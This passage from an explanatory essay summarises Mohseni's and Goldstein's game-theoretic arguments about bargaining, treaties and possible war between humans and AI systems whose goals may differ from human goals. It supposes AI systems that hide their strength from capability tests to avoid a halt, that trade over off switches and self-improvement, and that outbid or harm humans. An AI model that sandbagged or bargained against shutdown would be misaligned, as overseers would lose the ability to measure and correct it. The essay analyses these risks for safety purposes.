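Mohseni argues that this exception will come to cover the cases that matter most. In the model, an AI system that does not care about people will leave them only as much as their co-operation is worth to it. Suppose people need 20 per cent of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the system could produce 70 per cent of its output without them, their help is worth 30 per cent, and both sides can gain from trade. If it could produce 90 per cent alone, their help is worth only 10 per cent. They could then get 20 per cent only if they could also destroy more than a tenth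 of what the system could produce alone.

This calculation doesn't include the system's capability. A system that became ten times as productive but still needed people for 30 per cent of its output would have the same reason to trade with them. Mohseni therefore wants people to monitor how much AI systems still depend on human labour, chips and power, as well as what the systems can do. Whoever controlled something that AI systems couldn't get elsewhere would have the bargaining power, and that might be a few chip companies rather than people in general.

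An AI system that didn't need humans could harm them without starting a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. An accurate estimate of its strength might then lead to a peaceful agreement that left people worse off than before AI. Some people think that such a system would leave humans alone, and Mohseni accepts this if the system can get what it wants without taking anything that people have.

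### Deals that change the balance

AI systems that keep improving create a commitment problem. Goldstein points out that some of the things the two sides would most want to negotiate would shift power between them. For example, an AI system would become weaker if it accepted an off switch and stronger if it won the right to improve itself. A compromise that allowed a little self-improvement would still shift power slightly.

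Mohseni considers people who can halt AI progress now but may later lose the power to do so. Suppose halting it would give them 6 and the AI system 4. Letting the system grow would create 30 to share, but the system would then be strong enough to leave them only 3. They therefore halt it, although both sides would prefer a split of 8 for people and 22 for the system. A device that bound the system to a promise of that split would solve this, and Mohseni thinks people should build one before they lose their bargaining power. They could use capability tests to find out how long they have, unless AI systems have already learned to hide their strength because of the threat of a halt.

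Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies have often stopped at a river or spared each other's cities, because each could see the other doing the same. AI systems might have no cities to spare, and their data centres might be inside human cities. He suggests publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster, or giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica. Better estimates of who would win wouldn't provide these limits.

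### Should people treat AI systems as a party at all?

AI developers say they want to build systems that share human goals. If they succeed, humans and AI systems will have nothing to fight over, and work on treaties with AI systems could distract developers from that aim. Some concessions could also be dangerous, because a hostile AI system with property rights could accumulate resources for a war.

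Goldstein replies that nobody yet knows how to reliably give AI systems the right goals. In a survey he cites, the median AI researcher put the chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. He wants institutions that would make co-operation worthwhile for AI systems whatever their goals. Neither he nor Mohseni needs to assume that AI systems are conscious. Mohseni's model requires only that they act as if they had preferences.

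Mohseni thinks bargaining can give people time to work on AI systems' goals but can't replace that work. Once AI systems don't need people, they have to care about people, and in the model they have to care more as they become more capable. Suppose people still need a fifth of all resources, and a system divides its concern between human welfare and its own goal. At least 24 per cent of its concern must be for people at a capability of 1 in the model's units, and at least 97 per cent at a capability of 100. The exact numbers depend on the units, and the requirement rises this far only if the system can always use more resources and people's needs don't shrink as technology improves.

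Developers can retrain a model if they find that its goals conflict with theirs, which no government can do to a rival. While retraining is still possible, knowing a model's goals is probably more useful than knowing who would win a war against it, and capability tests don't measure those goals.
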